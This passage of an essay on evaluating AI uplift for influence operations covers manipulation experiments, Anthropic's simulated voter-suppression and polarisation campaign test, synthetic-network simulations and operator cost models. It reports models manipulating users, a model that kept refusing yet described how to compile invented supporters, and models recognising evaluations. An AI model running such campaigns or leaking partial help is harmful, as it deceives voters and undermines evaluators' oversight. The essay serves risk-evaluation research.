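Here a is the share of people who changed their minds after talking to the AI, and c is the share who did so after reading the cards. Suppose half of the participants change their minds after talking to the AI. If 20% do so after reading the cards, the odds ratio is 4. If someone writes better cards and 40% change their minds after reading them, the odds ratio falls to 1.5, although the AI is as persuasive as before.

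Something like this may have happened in the health experiments, where the cards were unusually effective. They presented their arguments as reviews from a focus group, which may have appealed to people more than the analysts' views on the finance cards or the summaries of search results on the policy cards. But the model may also have done worse on health, where participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable than on the other subjects. The researchers suspect its safety training made it stick more rigidly to its instructions.

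Slanted cards are a sensible baseline for judging uplift, because an operator can already publish slanted text without a chatbot. However, the study tested only one model, so it can't show whether Gemini 3 Pro persuades people better than its predecessors or a model that anyone can download. A changed belief also doesn't necessarily mean that manipulation worked, since a good argument may have changed people's minds. In the finance experiments, the conversation may simply have helped participants understand the task.

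Responses differed between countries on all 12 measures. Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action on policy and health, even though their beliefs strengthened less often, so belief change was a poor guide to which population would act. But this comparison pooled the experimental conditions, so it shows only that people in the three countries responded differently to the tasks. The AI's advantage over the cards might still be similar in all three.

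The study also leaves out much of what influence operations do. It covers only text conversations between one person and one model, not the use of AI to produce content for other kinds of campaign. Real targets can search the web or ask a friend, but participants in the policy experiments could not leave the browser window, because they might have looked up the campaign groups and found that they did not exist.

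### Manipulative language as a proxy

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive. Counting how often a model tries to manipulate people would be more convenient, and evaluators could do it before the model's release. Akbulut and colleagues point out that such a count could serve as a test if manipulation attempts predicted changes in belief or behaviour, so they checked for that relationship.

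The researchers looked for eight techniques, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. They compared another language model's judgments with thousands of human annotations, then used that model to search the policy conversations for the techniques. The manipulative version used at least one technique in 30.3% of its replies, and the goal-only version did so in 8.8%.

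The manipulative version produced manipulative replies about 3.4 times as often as the other version, but the two did not differ significantly on any of the four policy measures. An evaluator who counted only manipulative replies would have considered the manipulative version much more dangerous.

The finding does not prove that manipulation is useless, partly because the two groups' experiences overlapped more than the rates per reply suggest. If each reply had an independent chance of containing a manipulative technique, about 37% of five-reply conversations with the goal-only version would include at least one (1 − 0.912⁵), compared with 84% for the manipulative version.

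Some techniques may also have cancelled others out. Participants were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned other people or encouraged participants to doubt the world around them. None of the techniques was significantly associated with what participants did afterwards.

These associations are weaker evidence than the comparison between the two versions, because the researchers randomised which version each person got but not which conversations contained an appeal to fear. The model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting, which would make these appeals look counterproductive even if they helped a little.

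The manipulative version beat the goal-only one on one belief measure in finance and one in health, so instructions to manipulate sometimes mattered. The researchers counted techniques only in the policy conversations, so the study does not show how often each version used them in finance or health. They conclude that using the techniques more often does not consistently predict success. This may be because a model can persuade people well enough with facts, which Hackenburg and colleagues found matter more than tailoring a message to the person.

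Like detectability, the frequency of manipulative language is a plausible measure that is easy to collect but can mislead an evaluator about the effect on people. It needs even fewer participants than detectability, since software can do the counting. But in the one subject area where the researchers measured both frequency and effect, a large difference in frequency came with no detectable difference in effect.

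### Anthropic's campaign test

Anthropic's evaluation tests how much of an operation a model can run by itself. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, the company introduced it in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that reports its tests of that model. The model works as an agent, taking a series of actions through software tools instead of only answering questions. Its task is to run a campaign for several weeks across simulated social media platforms, where it can set up accounts, post and track how its posts perform. The platforms ban accounts and limit their activity, so the model has to adapt to keep the campaign going.

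The test has two scenarios, voter suppression and domestic polarisation. In the first, the model poses as ordinary citizens to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate. In the second, it tries to find divisions within a country's population and inflame them. Each model attempts each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels, which makes 48 runs. The levels differ in the number of personas, the set of platforms and the length of the campaign. Anthropic scores each run out of 32 against a rubric and publishes, for each scenario, the median of the eight runs at the highest level.

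To measure what a model can do, rather than what it will do, Anthropic uses a helpful-only version, which has had less training to refuse harmful requests. The table gives the published medians.

| Helpful-only version of | Voter suppression | Domestic polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
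| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

The scores for Mythos 5.1 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September. Mythos 5.1 scored 5.5 points higher than Mythos 5 in the first scenario and 5 points higher in the second. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described that model's helpful-only version as more capable at this task than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1.

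Mythos Preview does not belong in the table because Anthropic rebuilt the test in July 2026, when it released Opus 5. In the new version, accounts are harder to set up, models can read the replies to their posts, and the operator can change the campaign's objective halfway through. Anthropic also revised the rubric to make scoring more consistent and raised the number of runs at each level from three to eight. Any of these changes could explain a difference between an old score and a new one.

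The fully trained models refused both tasks, which break Anthropic's rules. The scores therefore indicate what an operator might achieve by bypassing the safety training, or by using another developer's model of similar ability that does not refuse. They do not measure what a customer can get from Claude.

Refusing an entire campaign is also easier than refusing every part of one. In a separate test on elections, a user repeatedly reframed a request for a list of invented supporters. Mythos 5.1 kept declining but described how someone could compile one, which Anthropic acknowledges could make the task easier. Refusals do not necessarily improve from one model to the next. According to Anthropic, Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 in extended conversations about influence operations.

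### Why Anthropic called the result inconclusive

Anthropic's framework for severe risks defines two tiers of capability for harmful manipulation. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally require several sophisticated actors. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive operation from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. A Tier 2 model must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust and manipulate people's beliefs over a long period without their knowing.

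Human detection is relevant to this definition because Tier 2 requires that targets stay unaware of the manipulation. Someone who knows she is chatting with an AI could still meet that condition, as many of Google DeepMind's participants probably did.

Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive for two reasons. First, the test had become saturated, meaning that the model scored too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish levels of ability near the threshold. Only 2.5 points remained in the voter suppression scenario and 3.5 in the polarisation scenario, so another improvement as large as the last one would not fit on the scale. Second, Tier 2 depends partly on effects that only people can experience, such as coming to trust someone, but Claude played the campaign's targets in the test.

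Both are good reasons to doubt that the model has reached Tier 2, but neither is evidence that it hasn't. A model that passes nearly everything a test can measure may be at the threshold or well beyond it. Given this uncertainty, Anthropic chose to keep strengthening its safeguards while it develops a more realistic evaluation.

The line between the tiers is also hard to place. In July, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation and would need substantial human direction. Its score in the polarisation scenario, 26.0, was only 2.5 points below Mythos 5.1's, although the gap was 6 points for voter suppression. Each score is the median of eight runs, and the published tables do not show how much the runs varied. A score out of 32 also does not translate directly into a percentage of human oversight, because a model could do well on most of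 the rubric and still need a person at one crucial step.

A competently run campaign may still attract no attention. The Kenyan operator whom Anthropic caught could produce batches of plausible posts but had no real audience. On a simulated platform, the designers decide how many users there are and what those users notice. A high score on such a platform therefore shows that a model can carry out the steps of an operation and recover from setbacks, but it is much weaker evidence that the operation would reach or influence a real audience.

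### Operations in synthetic social networks

Some university researchers also use simulations to estimate the effect on an audience. *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks* (Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues, 2026) uses networks of 1,000 artificial users with ages, occupations and interests. Preset probabilities, based partly on these traits, determine when each user reads, posts or shares, and Google's Gemini writes its messages. Each user sees posts from the accounts it follows.

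The researchers varied the attacker's share of accounts from 0% to 45%, in seven steps, and ran each setting five times. They tested three strategies: introducing a new narrative, amplifying an already popular one, and replying to a popular narrative with a competing one.

They recorded two outcomes. Reach was the share of ordinary users who read at least one of the attacker's messages. Belief change covered only the users whom the operation reached. To measure it, the researchers gave a language model a user's characteristics and the posts that user had read, then asked five questions about the narrative, such as whether it was true. They did this once before exposure and four times during the simulation. The answers became a list of five numbers between 0 and 1. If P is the list from before exposure and Q the final one, the belief change is their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

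JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how much one set of proportions, P, differs from another, Q. It is 0 when P and Q are identical and grows as they diverge.

This measure has two drawbacks. It gives the size of a change but not its direction, so a user who turns against the attacker's narrative can score as highly as one who adopts it. It also compares proportions that add up to 1, so the researchers have to normalise the answers first. If they divide each answer by the total, a large change can disappear. A user who answers 0.2 to all five questions before exposure and 0.8 to all five afterwards would show a belief change of zero, because every answer becomes 0.2 both times. The researchers also tracked the average belief, which avoids both problems.

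A new narrative's reach was low and varied a lot when the attacker had few accounts. Reach passed 80% when the attacker controlled 30% of all accounts, and was close to 100% at 45%. The researchers included these high shares as stress tests. An operator could hardly control a third of the accounts on a large platform, but might in a small group.

Without any attack, users' average agreement with the narrative declined over time. A small operation slowed the decline, while a large one increased agreement. Someone who compared beliefs only before and after the small operation would have concluded that it failed or backfired. Researchers can avoid this mistake in a simulation by running it again without the attacker, but those who study real operations seldom have such a comparison.

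Of the three strategies, amplification reached the most users, while replying with a competing narrative changed beliefs the most. If this also holds among people, reach alone would be a poor guide to persuasion. However, each strategy had a different subject. The new narrative was about immigration, the amplified one about China, Europe and the United States, and the competing one about the war in Ukraine. As Buitrago López and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison therefore does not show that one strategy is better in general.

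*IO Factory*, the larger simulation by Olejnik and colleagues, uses a preset rule for attitude change, which at least makes the designers' assumption explicit. Buitrago López and colleagues have no such rule and instead rely on a language model to simulate how a person with given characteristics would respond. This is also an assumption, but it is harder to inspect.

### Simulated targets

The outcome of a simulation can depend on which language model is used for the audience, as Bouleimen and colleagues found with repeated posts. This is one of several reasons to doubt that simulated people respond as real people do.

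Simulated users also remember more than real ones do. In Buitrago López and colleagues' experiments, the model received every post a user had read so far each time it answered questions about that user's beliefs. People skim posts and forget most of them within days. A simulated user might therefore be too easy to influence, but it might also be too consistent, because the model can spot a contradiction between two posts that a person would have read a week apart.

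A simulated target can change the attacker's behaviour as well. Akbulut and colleagues generated artificial policy conversations alongside their real ones. Both versions of the model used manipulative techniques more often with simulated participants than with real ones, probably because the two groups behaved differently. Even for measuring only how often a model manipulates, the simulation would have given too high a figure.

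When the attacker and its targets come from the same family of models, similar training may shape both the appeals the attacker writes and how the targets respond. An appeal written by Claude could work well on characters played by Claude but fail to persuade people. Nobody has shown that this inflated Mythos 5.1's score, but Anthropic could check by having other companies' models play some of the targets.

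Models may also recognise that they are being tested. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 43% of transcripts in Anthropic's behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2 showed internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. These audits were separate from the campaign test, and they do not show whether such awareness would make a simulated campaign better or worse. A model that knows it is not interacting with real people might take risks it would otherwise avoid, or make less effort.

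Researchers could test simulated targets by showing them and real people the same messages, then checking whether both groups rank the messages in the same order. If the rankings matched, evaluators could use the simulation to compare models even if it exaggerated the size of every effect. If the rankings differed, a higher score in the simulation might mean only that a model had become better at persuading other models.

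### Realism, cost, repeatability and ethics

| Design | Realism | Cost | Repeatability | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection test | Real people, but they judge origin and not the message | Low, often under 100 people per model | High | Few concerns |
| Google DeepMind's manipulation study | Real people and small real stakes, in a single conversation | High, 10,101 people for one model | Moderate, since it needs new participants each time | Deceives volunteers, then debriefs them |
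| Anthropic's campaign test | A whole operation, but on simulated platforms with simulated people | Computing time and the work of building the simulation | High until the test changes or saturates | No human targets, but needs a model with weakened safety training |
| Synthetic social networks | A whole audience, with assumed or model-generated beliefs | Computing time, which limits the size of the network | High, including runs without an attack | No human targets |

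Cost affects which questions evaluators can answer. Anthropic has published comparable campaign scores for five models, which show how quickly ability is growing. Doing the same with Google DeepMind's design would take thousands of new participants for each model. Recruiting fewer would save money but make it harder to distinguish a small difference from no difference. Even the existing study's nonsignificant results do not rule out small effects.

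Simulations are easier to repeat, but only while their parts stay the same. Anthropic's changes in July mean that its new scores can't be compared with its earlier ones, and an academic simulation that relies on a commercial model will change if the company updates or withdraws that model. Google DeepMind's study would also be hard to compare with a later one, because people's familiarity with chatbots is changing quickly. A difference between two studies a year apart could come from the participants as well as the model.

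Ethical limits also determine what researchers can learn. Google DeepMind's researchers were not allowed to cause real harm, so they used fictitious funds and supplements, and participants risked no more than a small bonus. An internal review board chaired by independent academics oversaw the study. At the end, participants watched a video explaining the deception and had to pass a quiz. This debriefing protected them much better than the Reddit experiment protected its users, but it also prevented the researchers from observing how long the changed beliefs would have lasted.

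That makes it especially hard to test one part of Anthropic's Tier 2 definition, manipulating people's beliefs over a long period without their awareness. Testing this directly would mean leaving people misled for weeks or months. Researchers could ask volunteers to agree in advance to a long study that might involve deception, and limit it to harmless beliefs about fictitious products. But people who know they might be deceived may be more suspicious than an operation's real targets, and a belief about an invented food supplement is much easier to change than loyalty to a political party.

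## Which measures fit which kind of operation

Google DeepMind's manipulation study and Anthropic's campaign test measure things that a detection test misses, but neither suits every kind of operation. An experiment with chatbot conversations does not show whether a forged recording would change votes, and a model that can run a campaign well may be unable to forge a recording. Evaluators need to decide which attack they are worried about before choosing a measure. The table compares five measures.

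| Operation | Whose detection matters | When it must come | Detectability as a guide | Better measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged recording of a candidate just before a vote | Journalists and the candidate's team, then voters | Early enough for a correction to reach voters before the polls close | Good, if the test uses the best forgery an operator could make | Number of voters reached before exposure, and the effect that remains after a correction |
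| Network of fake personas posting comments | The platform and outside investigators | Before the accounts have built an audience | Partial | How long the network survives, and how many real people it engages per hour of the operator's work |
| Mass-produced articles for search engines and chatbots | The companies that run the search engines and chatbots | Before their systems index or retrieve the articles | Poor | How often answers to ordinary questions repeat the planted claim |
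| Openly synthetic memes and videos | Hardly anyone's | No deadline | Poor | Change in attitudes and sharing, compared with people who never saw the material |
| Long one-to-one conversations | The target | Before the target trusts the persona enough to act | Good if the persona poses as human, poor if the target knows it is a chatbot | Change in beliefs and actions over weeks, and the share of targets who notice the manipulation |

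Recognising a forged recording removes much of its effect, although roughly 30% to 50% of the effect remained in experiments with a faked bribery confession. Journalists matter more than the average viewer because they can warn voters who noticed nothing, and they can often expose a forgery without spotting any sign of AI. In the 112 British cases that Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues studied, fact-checkers found details that contradicted known facts in 63, noted that there was no credible report of the event in 60, and had a statement from the person or organisation concerned in 32. A candidate, for example, can say at once that she was in another city that day. Audio without video was the hardest to judge, partly because the voice might belong to a skilled impersonator, so an evaluator should test the two separately.

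A reader who recognises one fake persona's comment as AI-written does little to stop the other accounts, but a platform can compare all of them. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, collected 353,223 posts and comments from public Telegram channels and Reddit communities and scored these sources on four signs of coordination: limited vocabulary, posting in bursts, shared phrases and similar meaning. The Russian channel Rybar scored highest on similar meaning but lowest overall, because its Russian posts had a varied vocabulary and shared almost no phrases with the English-language channels. A platform that relied on one sign could easily reach the wrong conclusion. The sources were public outlets with known political leanings, so the study does not show how well the overall score would catch covert personas.

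Personas may also be detectable because they are too consistent. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) had small language models play eight political characters in online debates. The models kept to their assigned style and views so steadily that he suggests using this stability to detect them. A test with single comments would miss it, because it shows only across many posts. The table still rates detectability as a partial guide, because readers who recognise a crowd as artificial have no reason to take it as evidence of public opinion.

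People may never open the articles that an operator writes for search engines and chatbots. A chatbot can retrieve an article and repeat its claim in different words, so people don't see any awkward phrasing in the original. Even people who visit the site may not notice that AI wrote the text. Readers in the JudgeGPT study recognised truthful AI text as AI-written only 44.6% of the time, and Loth and colleagues suggest that such text could build a site's credibility before the site publishes something false.

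Researchers can test this kind of operation without putting false stories on the public web. They could give a chatbot a fixed collection of documents and ask it several hundred neutral questions, then add the operator's articles to the collection and ask the same questions again. If the planted claim appeared in 2% of the answers before and 12% afterwards, the articles would account for the increase of ten percentage points. The result would depend on the chatbot and how many other documents covered the subject, so the test should include both obscure and heavily reported topics.

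Openly synthetic memes are the simplest case because their creators expect viewers to know that AI made them. Such a meme can succeed completely even if nearly every viewer identifies it as synthetic. A detection test could still show how many viewers mistake a cartoonish video for a real recording, but that is a different risk from the one the creator intended.

In long conversations, the importance of detection depends on whether the target already knows they are talking to an AI. Google DeepMind's participants knew this and still changed their views. Someone who has confided in a supposed fellow activist for two months would probably react very differently to learning that the activist is an AI. Even when detection matters, a test with single messages would be a poor guide to whether the target will notice something wrong over a long conversation. If a target has a 2% chance of noticing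 on any given day, the chance of noticing within 60 days is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. The real chance might be lower, since trust grows and people explain away oddities in a friend, but only a test that lasts for weeks could measure this effect.

### Describing an operation and its spread

Evaluators can take their list of what operators do from DISARM, an open catalogue that volunteers began in 2019 under the name AMITT. Its four phases, according to DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Phases*, are plan, prepare, execute and assess. Each phase contains specific techniques with their own codes, such as T0090 for creating fake accounts. Organisations including the European Commission and the French government label reports with these codes so that analysts can compare operations. According to DISARM Foundation's *FAQs*, the catalogue covers behaviour and leaves users to judge content.

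An evaluator can mark which techniques in a threat model the AI model could take over, and where someone might detect it. Buitrago López and colleagues built three simulated operations from DISARM techniques, all of which began with choosing an audience and creating fake accounts. In the operation that attacked an existing narrative, the accounts then wrote a competing narrative, distorted facts and replied to other users' posts. Of these steps, only the writing resembles what people judge in a detection test.

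The ten-phase kill chain by Nimmo and Hutchins serves a similar purpose but focuses on where defenders can intervene. Breaking a single link can disrupt at least part of an operation. In one hypothetical example, an operator registers accounts with an unusual email provider and gives them AI-generated faces from a particular program. Investigators who learn to look for that combination might find further accounts before those accounts post anything, so the operation can fail even if users find every face convincing.

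Both frameworks describe what an operator does but do not measure whether the operation works. The breakout scale, which Ben Nimmo set out for Brookings in 2020, rates how far an operation's content has spread. Anthropic used this kind of rating for the operations it disrupted.

| Category | How far the content spreads | Nimmo's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | A Polish Twitter campaign in 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died out within hours |
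| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading further | The Internet Research Agency's Instagram accounts of 2019 |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before mainstream media reported on it |
| 4 | Mainstream media | An Iranian operation's false story about Qatar and the World Cup, which Reuters briefly reported |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent figures | WikiLeaks' offer to host material that Russian military intelligence had stolen |
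| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The resignation of the Democratic Party's chair after the release of stolen emails |

The scale has an advantage over raw view counts, which may include fake accounts or count the same person many times. It also lets researchers follow an operation over time, since an operation can move down the scale as well as up. But a category indicates only potential impact. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston, and the invitation to one of them encouraged people to bring firearms. That invitation seems to qualify the operation for the top category. Fewer than a dozen people came to the anti-Muslim rally and about 60 to the counter-protest, and nobody was hurt. Nobody outside the agency knows whether it considered the rallies a success.

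*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes adding measures for operators who do not want a large audience. These would cover individual conversations with AI, integration into communities, and information that ends up inside AI models. The breakout scale therefore suits forged recordings and memes better than private conversations or articles written for chatbots. It also can't rate a model before release, because it describes content already in circulation.

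### What a model saves an operator

A cost estimate can be made before release. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, asks how much an operator saves when employees review a model's drafts instead of writing every post themselves. If w is the hourly wage and L is the number of posts a person writes per hour, a human-written post costs w/L. With a model, a usable post costs

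(w / (αL) + IC) / p.

Here α is how many times faster a person can generate and review a draft than write a post, IC is the cost of running the model for one draft, and p is the share of drafts that are usable, perhaps after light editing. Dividing by p accounts for the drafts the reviewer rejects.

Musser took wages and writing speeds mainly from press reports about Russian troll farms. Wages ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output from 5 to 25 posts an hour. The range for α, from 2 to 10, came from studies of programmers who used AI, and IC was based on commercial prices in 2023. The midpoints are $5.47 for w, 15 for L, 6 for α and about $0.01 for IC. With these values and a model whose drafts are usable 75% of the time, the calculation is as follows:

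- A human-written post costs 5.47 / 15, or about 36.5 cents.
- Reviewing one draft costs 5.47 / (6 × 15), or about 6.1 cents. Running the model brings this to 7.1 cents.
- A usable post therefore costs 7.1 / 0.75, or about 9.4 cents.

The operator saves about 27 cents per post, or $2.7 million over a campaign of ten million posts. Musser's own results differ slightly because he drew 10,000 combinations of values from the full ranges. In his simulation, the average human-written post costs 44 cents, since slow writers raise the average more than fast ones lower it. The average saving on ten million posts is about $3 million, with a 95% range from $430,000 to $9.4 million. On average, a model starts to save money when 25% of its drafts are usable (range 12% to 51%).

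Prices for running language models have fallen a great deal since 2023, but most of the expense of a usable post in the example is the reviewer's time. The post would still cost 8.1 cents if the model cost nothing to run. A model that needed no reviewer would save far more, since an unreviewed post would cost about one cent even at the 2023 midpoint price. An evaluator who wants to know how much newer models help should therefore measure how much checking their drafts need.

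Detectability can be part of this calculation. Suppose an operator rejects every draft that sounds like AI, and that this is 70% of them. Then p is 0.3 and a usable post costs about 23.6 cents. That is still 35% less than a human-written one, so a model can be worth using even if its text is often recognisable.

Musser counts only the cost of content and acknowledges that maintaining accounts may cost more. His model also leaves out any improvement in quality, such as posts without a foreign writer's mistakes. Not all operators try to save money, either. A government office whose budget depends on the size of its staff may have little reason to replace staff members.

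### Uplift against what?

An evaluator should measure a new model's uplift against what an operator can already do using human writers, ordinary software and existing AI models.

In the cost example, the estimated saving depends heavily on the baseline. Compared with human writers, the model with 75% usable drafts saves $2.7 million on ten million posts. Suppose a free model costs the same to run and is 90% as reliable, so 67.5% of its drafts are usable. A usable post from the free model costs about 10.5 cents, so the new model adds a saving of about one cent per post, or $105,000 in total. The $2.7 million figure is also correct, but most of that saving is available from the free model.

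A low figure of this kind may mean that free models already provide most of the same help, so it does not show that the new model is safe. Evaluators should report both comparisons, because a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what the model would add, while a government preparing for an election needs to know what operators can do in total.

Researchers could test uplift directly by randomly assigning small teams to use no generative AI, the best free model, or the new model. Every team would get the same budget, hours and assignment, which would concern a fictitious local dispute. The new model should be a helpful-only version, since otherwise the test may measure its refusals. The teams would post on a closed website for volunteers who had agreed in advance to take part in a study that might involve deception.

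The test should record more than whether a team succeeded. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for measuring success at several points along a task and documenting how people use the AI. In an influence operation, those measures could include usable posts per hour, the number of languages, how many personas a team can keep consistent, how many accounts survive a platform's detector, and how far readers' opinions move. A single overall result would not show, for example, if a model tripled a team's output without changing anyone's mind.

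Each team in an uplift test counts as one observation, so five teams that write 10,000 posts each provide five observations. Similarly, in each of their main simulation designs, Olejnik and colleagues compared 13 runs that included an operation with 13 matched runs that did not. Every run had 10,000 simulated citizens, but the statistical conclusions rest on the 13 pairs. Because skill varies between teams, a small uplift test might miss a substantial benefit, and recruiting enough teams is expensive.

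Measuring uplift in real influence operations is harder still, because they lack a comparable baseline to the one available for online scams. Lai and colleagues point out that scam researchers can use reported losses from before generative AI.

### A better detection test

Where detection does matter, evaluators can make the test resemble an operation much more closely. A better test would have these features:

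- Participants scroll through a feed without any warning and answer questions about it only afterwards. A comparison group sees an authentic version of the same item, so that researchers can subtract the suspicion that people feel towards real material.
- Most of the feed is authentic. One synthetic item among 50 is closer to ordinary browsing than an even split, and researchers report hits and false alarms separately.
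- A skilled operator chooses the synthetic items from several drafts within a fixed time. The number of rejected drafts also provides an estimate of p for the cost model.
- Some participants have already seen the item a few days earlier, since familiarity may make it look more authentic.
- Fact-checkers and platform detectors take separate tests with the tools they normally use. Watermarks were present in 36 of the British items, and 13 of these marks were invisible without Google's SynthID software. Platform detectors should receive whole networks of accounts instead of single posts.
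- Researchers record how long it takes before someone exposes the item. Items that nobody has exposed by the end count as lasting longer than the test, because leaving them out would make the model's output seem easier to catch.

The measured time should end when fact-checkers have enough evidence to show that the content is false, even if they can't prove that AI made it. Only 33 of the 112 British fact-checks stated without reservation that AI was involved. If the content accuses a candidate of taking a bribe at a meeting, proof that the meeting never happened is enough.

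Averaging these results into one score would hide important differences. Suppose fact-checkers eventually expose 90% of the forgeries from each of two models, typically after two hours for one and three days for the other. The final detection rates are equal, but exposure after three days would come too late for a vote the next day.

### One model, two ratings

The numbers in this example are invented, except for a retained effect of 0.3, which comes from one of the experiments with a faked confession. In an ordinary detection test, people spot a new video model's videos 70% of the time, compared with 90% for videos from the best free tool. An evaluator who looks only at the 70% might rate the model as low-risk for every purpose.

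Suppose an operator releases a forged recording 48 hours before the polls close. If nobody exposes it, one million voters will see it, at a steady rate. The platform removes it as soon as fact-checkers expose it. The better detection test provides the second and third rows of the table.

| | Free tool | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers who spot an average video when asked | 90% | 70% |
| Viewers who spot the operator's best draft in a feed after seeing it twice | 80% | 50% |
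| Time until exposure | 6 hours | 24 hours |
| Voters reached before removal | 125,000 | 500,000 |
| Share of the effect that survives, 1 − d(1 − r), with r = 0.3 | 44% | 65% |
| Equivalent number of fully deceived voters | 55,000 | 325,000 |

The last row is the number of voters reached multiplied by the surviving share. The new model has almost six times the effect of the free tool, so an evaluator should rate its uplift for forged recordings as high.

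Most of that difference comes from the time until exposure. If journalists exposed both recordings after six hours, perhaps because the candidate had been on live television at the supposed time of the meeting, the new model's total would be about 81,000, only 1.5 times the free tool's. An evaluator with a limited budget would learn more from asking fact-checkers to investigate the forgeries than from asking another thousand viewers to label them.

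The second operator uses the same two tools to make cartoonish videos that mock a candidate, and labels them all as AI-generated. Every viewer knows the videos are synthetic, and their effect doesn't depend on anyone believing they are real. If each tool's videos are equally funny and reach one million people, the new model provides no uplift for this purpose, even though the videos may influence many voters.

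The same model therefore gets a high uplift rating for forged recordings and a rating of zero for open memes. An evaluator who called it low-risk because of the 70% figure would be wrong about the recordings. They would be right about the memes, but only because a free tool can already do the same job. If the new model could make a thousand good jokes an hour and the free tool could not, the meme rating would rise even if detectability stayed the same.

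### Costs, comparisons and small laboratories

These tests cost more than asking 80 people to label articles, and their results are harder to compare. A detection rate can be reported the same way for every model, but measures of impact vary much more. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators a comparative study* notes that existing frameworks do not use the same terms for impact. If each laboratory designs its own campaign, nobody will know whether a higher score reflects a better model or an easier scenario.

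Laboratories could reduce this problem by sharing a few standard scenarios, including the same reference model in every test, and reporting how much better or worse a new model did than the reference. The reference should be a model that laboratories can download and keep. They can still use a standard detection test as an inexpensive first check, as long as nobody treats a high detection rate as proof of low risk.

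A small laboratory could start with the cost model, which needs no audience. Ten people could spend an hour writing posts and another hour reviewing a model's drafts, with half doing the tasks in the opposite order. With only ten people, the resulting values for L, α and p would be rough, but Musser had to use such wide ranges that even rough measurements on the right task would be an improvement.

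A single researcher can use ordinary computers to test automatically how consistently models play a persona. Olejnik had four small models write 11,520 replies to Reddit debates, and a locally run model made 115,200 judgments of whether the replies fitted the assigned characters. However, the judging model had also written some of the replies, and no person checked its scores. A laboratory that copies the design should use a judging model that wrote none of the replies and have people rate a sample. It would also need human readers to find out whether a consistent persona persuades anyone.

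A useful first experiment on forged recordings could be run with 600 participants. One third would see the forgery in a feed without a warning, another third would see it after learning that it was fake, and the rest would see an authentic clip with no accusation. The unwarned group's answers would give a detection rate with a margin of error of at most about seven percentage points. Comparing the three groups would give an estimate of r. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference in beliefs would be about 0.2 standard deviations, which is precise enough to detect the large effect of a convincing confession but not the small differences that AI labels make to policy arguments. Halving that margin would take four times as many people.

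A small laboratory probably cannot, on its own, test conversations that last for weeks or detectors that use private account data. Platforms could help by running their detectors on the laboratory's test accounts and reporting how long each network would have survived. Without that help, the laboratory should choose the test that fits its main concern. The 600-person experiment fits forged recordings, the cost test fits fake personas, and the fixed document collection fits articles aimed at chatbots.
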